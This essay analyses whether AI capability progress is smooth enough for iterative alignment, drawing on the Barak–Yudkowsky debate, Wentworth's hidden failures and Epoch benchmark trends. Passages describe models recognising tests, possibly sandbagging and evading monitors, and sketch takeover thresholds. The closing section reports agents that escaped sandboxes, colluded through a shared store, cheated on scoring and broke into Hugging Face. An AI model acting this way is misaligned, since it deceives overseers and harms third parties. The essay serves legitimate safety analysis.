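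The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already separated these questions in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). He places the critical try at the point when AI systems first gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone if they tried. From then on, safety depends on what the systems choose to do. This need not be alarming. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water could not learn from the mistake if it were poisoned, but has excellent reason to think it isn't. Engineers also sometimes get very hard things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, because they have practised in safer conditions that were similar enough. Carlsmith thinks the core worry is that no safe conditions will resemble the dangerous ones closely enough, especially if AI systems work against attempts to study them.

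The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one author's view rather than the institute's. The response calls OpenAI's position confusing because the company describes progress as continuous yet expects a world, within a few years, "more different from today's world than today's is from the 1500s". It argues that being able to predict an upheaval of that size does not make it safer.

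### Barak's case for many tries

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, called the book's outlook too "binary" in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). AI systems are better than people at some things and worse at others, so he expects different skills to pass the human level at different times, with no single moment that separates before from after. He also argues that people will have AI to help defend themselves, so their defences should improve as the dangers grow.

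Barak expects failures to become more severe just as gradually. He thinks many intermediate failures would come between a model leaking private data and a model killing everyone. In hacking, for example, AI might reach the level of a top expert in 2025, then a top team, then the most capable governments. He expects sizeable gaps between these stages, even though the length of task that AI can complete has been growing roughly fourfold a year. A developer would then apply the lessons of all its earlier problems to each slightly harder one, and would never have to leap from blocking requests for drug recipes to preventing a takeover.

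A commenter below the post, apparently Yudkowsky, denied that this closes the gap. The commenter argued that people can learn from their failures on one side of it, but on the other "failure kills the observer", and that moving between the two in small steps "does not change the need to generalize across them".

Barak does not think AI will be safe by default. He agreed that if AI systems deeply integrated into the world's infrastructure all turned malicious at once, they could do damage up to extinction. He thinks this is very unlikely to happen without a series of visible and growing failures first. His reply therefore depends on whether people can see the early failures, whether failures in weak systems resemble those in strong ones, and whether anyone acts on the early failures.

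### Failures that stay hidden

The alignment researcher John Wentworth described several ways trial and error can break down in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In one, a software executive worried about errors pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the software fails silently and the dashboard looks better while customers are no better off. Nobody has to intend this, because developers who report fewer errors earn more.

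Wentworth thinks that training a model on human ratings does the same thing. Raters miss some faults, so training favours answers whose faults they tend to miss. This can happen in weak models as well as strong ones. A related problem arises when nobody knows what to look for. In his example, someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works perfectly and shares the plans. They never ask whether other people could turn the generator into a bomb.

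Christiano is often on the other side of this debate, but Wentworth quotes him on the limits of trial and error, which works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. A police force can learn by experiment how to reduce reported crimes, but this is different from preventing crime, and the two can diverge over time. Christiano thought that people would notice such gaps and correct the measures for a while, until the system became too complex for them to understand. Gradual progress can therefore end badly even while every indicator improves.

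People who expect a smooth takeoff usually reply to the problem of hidden failures by saying that clumsy deceivers will come before skilled ones. Sam Marks made this point in response to Yudkowsky's 2022 list, and so does Barak, who expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually from one generation of models to the next. Developers could then observe it long before superintelligence, and Barak says that he and his colleagues have already observed some of it. This is a good reply where a model is trying to deceive people, but it is weaker against Wentworth's executive, because a fault in the raters' blind spot has no early stage in which a model tries clumsily to hide it and gets caught. Real-world use would expose some of these faults, but only where users can tell that something has gone wrong.

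Google DeepMind plans to stress-test its safeguards and put the results into a safety case, so that it does not have to rely on failures becoming obvious on their own. Of the three replies, this one deals best with hidden failures because it starts by assuming that one exists. It still needs tests and monitors that work.

That has become harder to take for granted, because researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that advanced models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Barak lists the effect of this on evaluations among the harder things to study. A model that recognises a test may behave just as well outside it, but its good behaviour during the test is weaker evidence that it will.

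Monitoring has also become less reliable in one respect. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, the model's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra got past OpenAI's monitors in some tests, but OpenAI had mostly told it to evade them, so the results show more about what Astra can do than what it tends to do. OpenAI also reported that Astra respected security boundaries better than Sol and, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

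These findings are hard to interpret together because a better-behaved model would receive fewer flags, but so might a model whose misbehaviour is harder to detect. OpenAI's separate alignment tests support the explanation that the model behaves better, though they would be weaker evidence if the model recognised them as tests.

The episode also gives some support to those who rely on continuity. Testing successive models revealed the decline, as Shah and colleagues had hoped, and OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit alignment without reading a model's reasoning. But Astra was already a strong model when the warning came, and the first that OpenAI had placed at its highest level of cyber capability.

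### Failures that appear only in stronger systems

Some failures may also not appear in weaker systems at all. Some researchers have recently become much more optimistic about alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough, and that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Transformer disagreed with the optimists. Yudkowsky and Soares would not expect the behaviour of present systems to settle the matter, because those systems all come from "before", when AI is not yet powerful enough to kill everyone.

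Barak calls this way of thinking "anti empirical" and asked what evidence from current AI would change his critics' expectations. One critic said that either of two results would. The first is for models to have failure rates near zero on present safety tests, and also for deleting users' code or lying in their reasoning. The second is for researchers to fully explain how the smallest version of GPT-2 works. Neither has happened, but the critic has at least named evidence that current AI could provide.

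Another commenter on Barak's post gave a simple example of the abrupt change in behaviour that Mowshowitz feared. Suppose an AI system's chance of succeeding in a takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the system knows this and will act only when the chance reaches 23 per cent. Everything looks fine for 22 days, and on the next day the system makes a full attempt. If it waited for 99 per cent, there would be no early attempt likely to fail. If its effort rose in proportion to its chance, people would see many feeble attempts and could learn from them. Nobody knows which of these patterns, if any, a real system would follow.

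Barak replied that many copies would be running and several companies would have models of similar ability, so some would probably act early and get caught. This depends on how alike the systems are. If twenty systems each had an independent 10 per cent chance of giving themselves away, the chance that at least one did so would be about 88 per cent. If they were copies of one model that always reached the same decision, it would be 10 per cent. Barak also thinks it risky if there is no competition and a company uses its models only internally. There would then be less variety among the systems and fewer outsiders to notice anything.

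A third commenter asked what would happen if models learned to hide misalignment long before they could take over. Suppose that in the invented series of models A to F, a misaligned model can reliably hide its aims at scores of 40 and above, and a takeover becomes possible at 70. Researchers can study the problem openly only in models below C, but their methods have to work on F, which uses eight times as much compute as C. Tests of D and E would find nothing wrong, however long they ran. A safety buffer would not fix this, because it gives a company time to build protections but no proof that they work. The commenter thought the example pessimistic but not implausible. Barak answered that researchers could still learn something useful from current and upcoming models, although they may learn that the problem is getting worse and nobody has a good solution.

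Soares gave a more general reason to expect trouble at higher capability levels when he argued in 2022 that a system's capabilities are likely to generalise further than its alignment. In his account, a system's false beliefs and bad plans fail in any environment, which corrects them, but nothing similar corrects goals its developers did not intend. If he is right, a model could keep its skills in a new situation and stop behaving well. The argument does not depend on a sudden jump in capabilities. However, it describes a tendency, and Barak would expect developers to see alignment methods weakening as models grew.

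Some harms are hard to detect because they take a long time and a large scale to appear, not because the system is highly capable. Wentworth mentions leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. It was in effect tested on the public, because a laboratory would have had to run a very large test for decades to discover the damage.

Carlsmith thinks some critical tries are avoidable. People could try to make sure that no single AI system can ever take over by itself, for example by improving defences and keeping power widely distributed. It would be harder to prevent a group of AI systems from being able to take over together, because people would probably rely on some of those systems to keep the others in check. Gradual change helps most with a third danger, in which many systems seek power separately, without any agreement. If this happened over a few days, it could overwhelm everyone,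 but if it happened over years, there would be time to notice and correct each case.

He also notes that a first critical try may not be the last, since developers may go on to build still stronger systems. Small steps then have a drawback, because a developer that takes them releases more models. If each of fifty successive models had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39 per cent. The real chances would not be independent, since a model that differs little from a safe one is probably safe too, though Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that last assumption.

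MIRI's response to OpenAI raises a related problem for the plan to have AI help with alignment. Making AI capable enough to help also brings it closer to being able to cause a catastrophe, and according to the response, nobody knows where these two levels lie or how far apart they are. On the scale of the invented series, if AI becomes good enough to help solve alignment at 55 and dangerous at 70, there is a period in which the plan could work. If the levels are reversed, there is no such period, however smooth progress is. Google DeepMind's hope that each aligned generation will help align the next also depends on AI becoming helpful before it becomes dangerous. Its stress tests don't remove the problem, because human testers may not be able to imitate an attacker much cleverer than they are.

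### Failures that people see and do not fix

Barak concedes most on this point. He can imagine people "explaining away" a series of growing failures and ending up in a very bad place, and says this possibility is why he and others study scheming and monitoring now. He insists only that people would have had many chances and missed them all, but that would not make the outcome any better for those living through it.

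People have responded inadequately to warnings before. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post said, without citing documents, that at least two people had separately worked out in classified reports how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. According to the commenter, officials thought the technical solution was too expensive. Instead, the manuals forbade operators to let the reactor get close to that state, although the control system did not display the key value they needed to tell they were near it. In Yudkowsky's main example, French commanders before the Second World War ignored war games suggesting that Germany could attack through the Ardennes.

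AI companies have sometimes done better, as OpenAI did when it paused its long-running internal model to fix the failures it had seen. But the pause was short, and the model was not yet a public product. Acting on a warning is harder when it means giving up a release or letting a competitor get ahead. A reader asked Barak to name the least worrying event that he would expect to lead to a pause in development. Barak answered that successes and failures along the way would provide useful information, but he named no event. Another commenter feared that companies would react very poorly to clear evidence of risk.

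Barak wrote in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that as people use AI for more important tasks, they will be willing to pay for more safety. He did not expect this to be enough, because AI is advancing faster than markets, other human institutions and technical safety work can adapt.

MIRI's author thinks that OpenAI has already disregarded one lesson. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that its alignment techniques relied on human supervision and would not scale to superintelligence. Its 2025 statement omits this and presents an earlier finding, that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws in summaries, as a method that scales. The dates are weaker evidence than the author suggests, since the critiques were an attempt to help people supervise work they could not easily judge alone. The author's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. OpenAI believes that more intelligent systems can help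 to align superintelligence, says that this is "not yet proven", and plans to gather the evidence while it builds them. The author thinks a company should first have to show that its plan will not kill everyone.

Google DeepMind's safety cases would put more of the burden on a company to justify continuing. If a company halts when it lacks a safety case, as Albanie suggested, it can't continue simply by ignoring a warning. How much this helps depends on who judges the safety case and whether they can reject it, because a company that has explained away a series of failures could do the same in a safety case.

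## Whether AI capabilities have jumped so far

A safety case for a new model relies on what its developer learned from earlier ones, so it matters how much successive models have differed. Shah and colleagues reviewed the evidence in April 2025 and concluded that large jumps in general capability are unlikely. Among models released since then, progress on the best-known broad index has followed a nearly straight line, but scores on some single tests have risen from almost nothing to almost perfect within months.

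### The evidence in April 2025

Google DeepMind argues from the history of technology that when thousands of researchers try to improve something, the work splits into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one of them rarely speeds up overall progress much. Suppose that progress depends on 25 problems of equal weight, and that in one year researchers make ten times the expected gain on one problem and the expected gain on the rest. If the gains add up, total progress that year is 36 per cent above normal. If every problem has to be solved before the whole works better, the other 24 limit progress and the breakthrough may have little effect.

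For evidence from outside AI, Shah and colleagues cite a 2021 search by Grace and colleagues for sudden leaps in measures that people were trying hard to improve. The search found several leaps equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Because they had looked so widely, Grace and colleagues still thought such a leap fairly unlikely in AI. This is a reasonable starting estimate, but it depends on the choice of measure. Each case was a leap on at least one measure of interest, and the same invention might show ordinary progress on another.

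Scores on broad benchmarks also seemed predictable. In 2024 Owen forecast the overall scores of large models on two big collections of tasks by extending the scores of smaller ones. For a model with ten times the compute, the forecasts were off by up to 20 percentage points, more than half of the roughly 33 points that a tenfold rise in compute adds in the invented series of models A to F. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error rate across 17 tasks to within one point from models that used a twentieth of the compute. Ruan and colleagues found that three underlying factors explain most of the differences between models on eight standard benchmarks. The main factor, which Shah and colleagues read as something like general competence, rose smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of compute.

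Performance on single tasks is harder to predict. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models, appear in larger ones, and could not have been forecast from the smaller models' scores. Shah and colleagues searched this literature for the most dangerous kind of gain, from chance level to above 90 per cent in one step. They found only a few, and on most tasks the reported gains did not exceed 50 percentage points. The exceptions included GPT-3's gain on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4's on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest for problems on which larger models do worse. In both cases the developer had raised training compute roughly tenfold or more, which companies rarely do in one step.

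Part of the abruptness may come from the way researchers keep score. Ruan and colleagues pointed out that a smooth curve can look broken when only five models cover a huge range of sizes, and their own method predicted abilities that others had called emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most apparent cases of emergence in one large benchmark involved multiple-choice or exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose that an answer has ten parts, that the model gets each part right independently, and that only a perfect answer counts:

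| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The underlying skill improves in equal steps from 50 to 90 per cent, but the score stays close to zero until the skill passes 70 per cent, then rises sharply. A score that gave partial credit would have shown steady progress throughout.

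The same arithmetic applies to a plan with ten steps that must all succeed, and such a plan earns no partial credit either. Shah and colleagues therefore doubt that the scoring argument helps their own case much. People often care whether the model finishes the job, and nobody knows how to predict that reliably from a smoother score. Researchers may also find the right smooth score only after they have seen the surprise, too late to forecast it. Some tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests, have no obvious smoother score.

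Academic studies may understate jumps in capability because they usually hold the prompts and tools fixed and change only the size of the model. Developers improve all of these together, and extra training after the main run can add a good deal of capability for little compute.

Shah and colleagues finally consider proposals for how a future jump could come about, and find them weak. They take the idea of a threshold effect most seriously, and their example is having a model reason step by step. Small models gain nothing from this, and large ones gain a lot. But average scores with the technique rise smoothly with model size, and the apparent threshold is only the point at which they overtake scores without it. The example deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because in September 2024, seven months before the paper appeared, OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at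 length, and they produced the clearest break so far in the general trend.

### How far ahead of the trend

AI Impacts' way of sizing a jump, in years of earlier progress, can be written as a formula:

jump in years = (actual score − score that the trend predicted for that date) ÷ earlier gain per year

For Model F in the invented series, this gives (70 − 53.3) ÷ 10, or twenty months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides the most useful trend for judging whether capabilities have jumped. Epoch AI developed the method with researchers from Google DeepMind. It combines results from over three dozen benchmarks into one scale, using at least four benchmarks per model. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch fits one straight line to the record-setting models that reason at length and another to the record-setting models that do not. Since September 2024, the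 line for reasoning models has risen 14 points a year, and the other line has risen 6.

OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7. That was 8.4 points above Epoch's trend line for models without long reasoning, which stood at about 134.3 that month, and put o1 about sixteen months ahead of the trend. Epoch would have expected another model without long reasoning to score between 129 and 139 nine times out of ten, and o1 was well above that range. Epoch drew the line later, using models up to February 2025, so a forecaster at the time would have had a slightly different one.

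Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this break was real. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. Separate lines for the two kinds of model did best on three of four measures: the index itself, a collection of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch found both "a one-off jump in performance" and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

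Mowshowitz named o1 as a possible phase change without comparing it with any trend. These figures give him some support, but they do not show that Google DeepMind's assumption failed. The commenter who replied to him as one of the Google DeepMind paper's authors called the steps between the GPT models firmly continuous, and in Epoch's data GPT-4 stands about 13 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo, more than o1's lead over the old trend line. Epoch also notes that developers were then using more compute to run their models and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Some or all of the sixteen months may therefore reflect larger inputs, but Epoch's data cannot show how much.

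The gains may also be less general than the index suggests. The measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can easily train for success. Epoch found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch might have missed an acceleration there, though, because the data include only about a year of models from before the change.

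GPT-6 Astra gives a cleaner test, because Epoch took the data for its trend line on 1 September 2026, two days before the model came out. The line predicted a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90 per cent range of 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch has published a score of 167 for Astra, and Lee reports 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. These scores put Astra about three to six weeks ahead of the line. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 and adding 14 or 15 points a year puts it at most one to two months ahead. The higher rate comes from an earlier Epoch AI analysis that placed the change of pace in April 2024. Epoch's uncertainty about a single model's score is roughly three points either way, or more than two months of progress, so Astra is indistinguishable from the trend.

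| Model | Score | Trend for comparison | Score on trend at release | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.7 | Models without long reasoning | 134.3 | 16 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | Reasoning models | 165.3 | 6 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | Models without long reasoning, extended to 2026 | 145.2 | 3.4 years |

The last two rows describe the same model. If a company redraws its trend line after every surprise, its newest model will usually be close to the line, so anyone who wants to use this measure as a trigger has to set the line in advance. Epoch's method already provides a way to do that. The September line predicts a score of 168.6 for 26 November 2026, and a score above 174.7 would fall outside the range.

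Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models now lead the index. Epoch gave them and four other models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. A general index can thus rise steadily to a record while the models still fall short of ordinary professional work. It is therefore easier to rule out that AI has already made the jump Google DeepMind fears most, straight to a system that replaces all human labour, than to rule out a smaller jump.

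Whether the line is straight also depends on how Epoch built the scale. Points on the index have no fixed size, so a gain from 150 to 160 may not be as much progress as one from 130 to 140. Developers train their models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, which could raise several measures together without an equal gain on other tasks.

On a second index, the measured gain from one model to the next depends heavily on the version used. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, scored Astra at 53 in September, six points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on an IT firm's blog, reports that the two models were 0.3 points apart on an earlier version of the same index. Artificial Analysis has since listed Astra at 57. In November PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported a score of 65 for Claude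 Fable 5.2. That could be a large step, but measuring it would require scores from a single version of the index and a trend for that version.

### Leaps on single tests

The most striking rise in scores in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI system must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. People can solve all the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, and Astra reached 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

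Whether Astra's score was a jump depends on how one draws the line. The best score rose by about 7.4 points a month from March to July. At that rate it would have stood at about 40 in early September, so Astra was about three months ahead. But percentages cannot keep rising in a straight line, since they stop at 100. A common alternative is to use odds, the number of successes for each failure:

| Date | Model and set-up | Score | Odds |
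|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best model at release | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% | 1.7 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, adapted set-up | 99.9% | 999 |

From March to July the odds roughly tripled every month. At that rate, the score in early September would have been about 66 per cent, slightly more than Astra achieved. The standard score is therefore on trend when measured in odds, but three months ahead on the other scale. Neither result is strong, because each trend is based on only two earlier scores.

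Astra's score of 99.9 per cent is harder to dismiss. It is more than five months ahead even on the scale of odds, but the same model scored far lower in the standard set-up. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard set-up discards the model's reasoning after every move, so that testers can compare different companies' models fairly, while the adapted set-up lets Astra keep it. This change added 37 points to Astra's score, which illustrates the elicitation problem that Shah and colleagues raised. It was not the destabilising case they feared, in which outsiders discover a method that improves a model already on sale. Still, a developer that had relied on the standard set-up would have badly underestimated its own model.

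Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, called Astra "a meaningful step change" in its ability to solve new environments and in how efficiently it learned to do so. His comment appeared in OpenAI's announcement and was quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The Foundation cautioned that its closed puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. But the result is relevant to goal drift, one of the risks that Google DeepMind deferred, because ARC-AGI-3 directly tests how well a model learns while it is running.

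In cybersecurity, OpenAI itself describes Astra as "a significant jump" in capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, against 78.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives more revealing figures for SRE-Bench, in which a model has to work out how a program functions without its source code:

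| | Solved in one attempt | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |

Sol already solved more than half the tasks, so the change from Sol to Astra across the whole test was not a jump from incapable to reliable. But Sol failed nearly a third of the tasks four times in a row, and Astra solved almost all of those. Even if Astra solved every other task on its first attempt, its single-attempt success rate on the tasks Sol failed four times must have been at least 62 per cent. On those tasks, OpenAI's models came close, in the eight weeks between the two releases, to the kind of leap that Google DeepMind considers too large. Sol was OpenAI's previous best model in this field, so the comparison does not show how far Astra moved beyond other companies' models.

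In May, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that results on its cyber tasks were running above the earlier trend. The finding is useful because it came from outside the companies and before Astra. Above-trend results in one field are compatible with approximately continuous progress, but a skilled attacker may need only a narrow gain in cyber capabilities.

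The largest jump by AI Impacts' measure came in robotics in November 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks AI systems that control robots by their odds of beating an older system called π0. Those odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. At the earlier pace, a ninefold rise would have taken about two and a half years, so the leading systems were over two years ahead of trend. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time also rose faster, from 17 to 25 per cent in the first period and then to 43 per cent in the second.

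Playground, which evaluates robot systems for their developers, built the index itself, so the figures need outside confirmation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports a result consistent with them. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, against 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1, released in September. Anthropic says the skill extends to tasks it never explicitly trained the model on.

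This resembles emergence, although Fable 5.1 could already do more than a quarter of the tasks, so the ability was not absent before. Playground's two highest-ranked systems are general language models, which have overtaken systems designed for robots. Ordinary progress in general ability can therefore cause a leap in a narrow field whose specialists were extrapolating a much slower trend. Those specialists would get little warning from a general index, even a perfectly smooth one.

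Playground's figures also show a weakness in the measure of jumps. On tasks that need precision, the index recorded no progress in the year to August, and then the leader's odds rose 21-fold. The measure divides a jump by the earlier rate of progress, which was zero here, so the jump comes out infinitely large. That result is little help in judging how dangerous or useful the jump is.

### The leaps against the three tolerances

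Google DeepMind tolerates surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. Most of the leaps of 2026 were narrow enough to meet the last condition. Epoch's overall index stayed close to its trend line when Astra appeared, and Lee's breakdown shows that the model's strengths were uneven. It set a record of 170 for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Reasoning models are the more serious case because they raised scores across many benchmarks, although the gains were mostly in mathematics and programming.

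It is harder to judge whether the gains were large enough to count as jumps. Fable 5.2 still fails about a third of the robot tasks, and Astra failed more than a third of ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up. Earlier models had scored between a quarter and a third on both tests, so developers had some warning. The exceptions are the tasks Sol could not do and any test where a change of set-up takes a model to nearly 100 per cent.

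Frequency is the hardest condition to judge, because Shah and colleagues give no number and reporters pick out the tests on which scores leapt. Suppose someone tracks 36 independent benchmarks and calls a gain on any of them surprising if it would happen by chance in one release out of twenty. About 84 per cent of releases would then produce at least one surprise, even if nothing unusual were happening. Three notable leaps within three months, in puzzles, cyberattacks and robotics, are therefore weak evidence that progress has become less smooth. They do suggest that special efforts to deal with surprises could become routine, since every release might bring one.

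OpenAI's next model looks like a more ordinary improvement. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of multi-step professional work and by 9 points on a test of scientific work, both at less than a third of the cost. A company or a criminal with a fixed budget can therefore run the better model more than three times as often. Test scores alone don't capture this increase in what AI can do.

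### Jumps that tests can miss

A smooth record of AI progress is reassuring only if the tests could have detected a jump. METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures, can no longer give precise estimates for the most capable models. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but only "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, because it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the horizon doubles about every four months, as the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have estimated, 16 hours would be close to the trend, while 48 hours would put Mythos about half a year ahead of it. METR could not have distinguished these two cases.

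ExploitBench can no longer measure further progress, because Astra has scored 100 per cent on it. According to noze, Astra scores 39.0 per cent on a version of the test that uses only flaws from the previous three months. This harder test leaves room for later models to improve, but one model's score isn't enough to measure the size of a jump. People tracking AI progress have to build harder tests before models reach the top score on the old ones, and give them to older models too. Otherwise they won't be able to measure the trend just when the strongest models arrive.

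Models may also perform differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Its results on some of OpenAI's biological tests fell slightly, and Mowshowitz worried that the model might be deliberately underperforming, though he had no direct evidence. If models did this, their scores could stay flat or rise gently while their abilities rose sharply.

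### Why outsiders cannot check the assumption

All these comparisons measure progress over time, whereas Google DeepMind's assumption is about progress relative to inputs. Testing it would require knowing how much compute, data and research effort went into each model, and companies mostly don't publish these figures. Artificial Analysis notes that OpenAI has not disclosed even the size of Astra. Shah and colleagues already faced this problem in their own review, where they had to use Epoch's estimates of training compute for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

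A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing figures. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the compute in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms doubled the effectiveness of that compute every eight months. Together, these trends increase effective compute about elevenfold a year. If that rate held while the index rose by 14 points a year, a tenfold increase in effective compute would correspond to a rise of about 13 points.

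Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5. If OpenAI used about twenty times as much effective compute for Astra, that gain matches the calculation. If it used only twice as much, the calculation predicts a gain of 4 points, less than a quarter of the actual gain. Astra would be in the same place on Epoch's graph in both cases, a few weeks ahead of the line. Research effort would complicate the comparison further, especially where AI systems now do part of the research.

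METR found an acceleration inside Anthropic, but Epoch's public trend line shows no matching break up to September 2026. Some of the difference comes from unreleased models, and some may come from the tests each group used.

A developer could test the assumption of continuous progress without revealing its secrets. Before training a model, it could forecast the model's score from the inputs it planned to use and give the forecast to an outside auditor. It could later publish only the difference between the forecast and the actual score.

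## What the companies' frameworks require and what they did in 2026

Both companies base their safety rules on capability thresholds, not on a forecast of this kind. When a model reaches a threshold, the company has the same duties whether the model got there by following the trend or in a single leap. In 2026 OpenAI and Google each had a model that might have crossed a threshold. OpenAI also halted parts of its training more than once, but never gave a jump in progress as the reason.

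### What a threshold requires

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

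The thresholds apply in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI puts several other worrying abilities in separate research categories, for which it is still developing tests. These abilities include working autonomously over long periods, deliberately underperforming, and undermining safeguards. A model that was very good at undermining safeguards would not reach the High or Critical threshold for that reason alone.

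In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets Californian and European law. The framework relies partly on legal compute thresholds, so a jump in capability without an increase in compute would not push a model over them.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, they cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and a combined category for machine-learning research and misalignment. The company has also added Tracked Capability Levels, one of which covers stealth and situational awareness, which could help a model evade human oversight. Google DeepMind therefore formally assesses an ability similar to one that OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves in its research categories.

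### When a model passes two levels between tests

A threshold rule is easiest to follow when a company's models reach the lower level well before the higher one. Suppose that High begins at 50 and Critical at 70 on some test of cyber ability, and that a company tests its newest model every three months, starting in month 0. If the scores are 48, 54, 60, 66 and 72, the company learns in month 3 that it has reached High and in month 12 that it has reached Critical, so it has nine months to prepare.

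Now suppose the score goes from 48 straight to 72 in month 3. The rule about release still works, because the company can delay releasing the model until both sets of protections are ready. The rule about development works much less well, because the model may have been above 70 for almost three months while staff ran it under protections meant for a model that scored 48. In that case, the company would have broken its own rule before it knew the rule applied, and could then only stop work until it had built the missing protections.

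One defence is to treat each model as if it were a level higher than its tests suggest. OpenAI did this for the lower threshold. Bloomberg Government reported in December 2025 that it was planning as though each new model could pose a High risk in cybersecurity. Doing the same for the upper threshold would mean guarding every High model as if it were Critical, which would cost far more.

OpenAI's models passed the two cyber thresholds one at a time. The company released the first model it treated as High in February 2026 and first suspected that a model was Critical in August. The gap was only six months, but it had intermediate models to learn from.

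### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's worst incident that year involved a model that the company had never rated Critical. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped the closed environments meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this. OpenAI did not intend to release that model.

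The test consisted of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. They were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, where they pooled their discoveries and divided the work. About 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there during the incident were among the 198 unsolved ones.

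No person directed the agents to attack another company. Most of them had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check whether they had found it by the proper method. The version OpenAI was using did not check this, so the extra effort did not help them.

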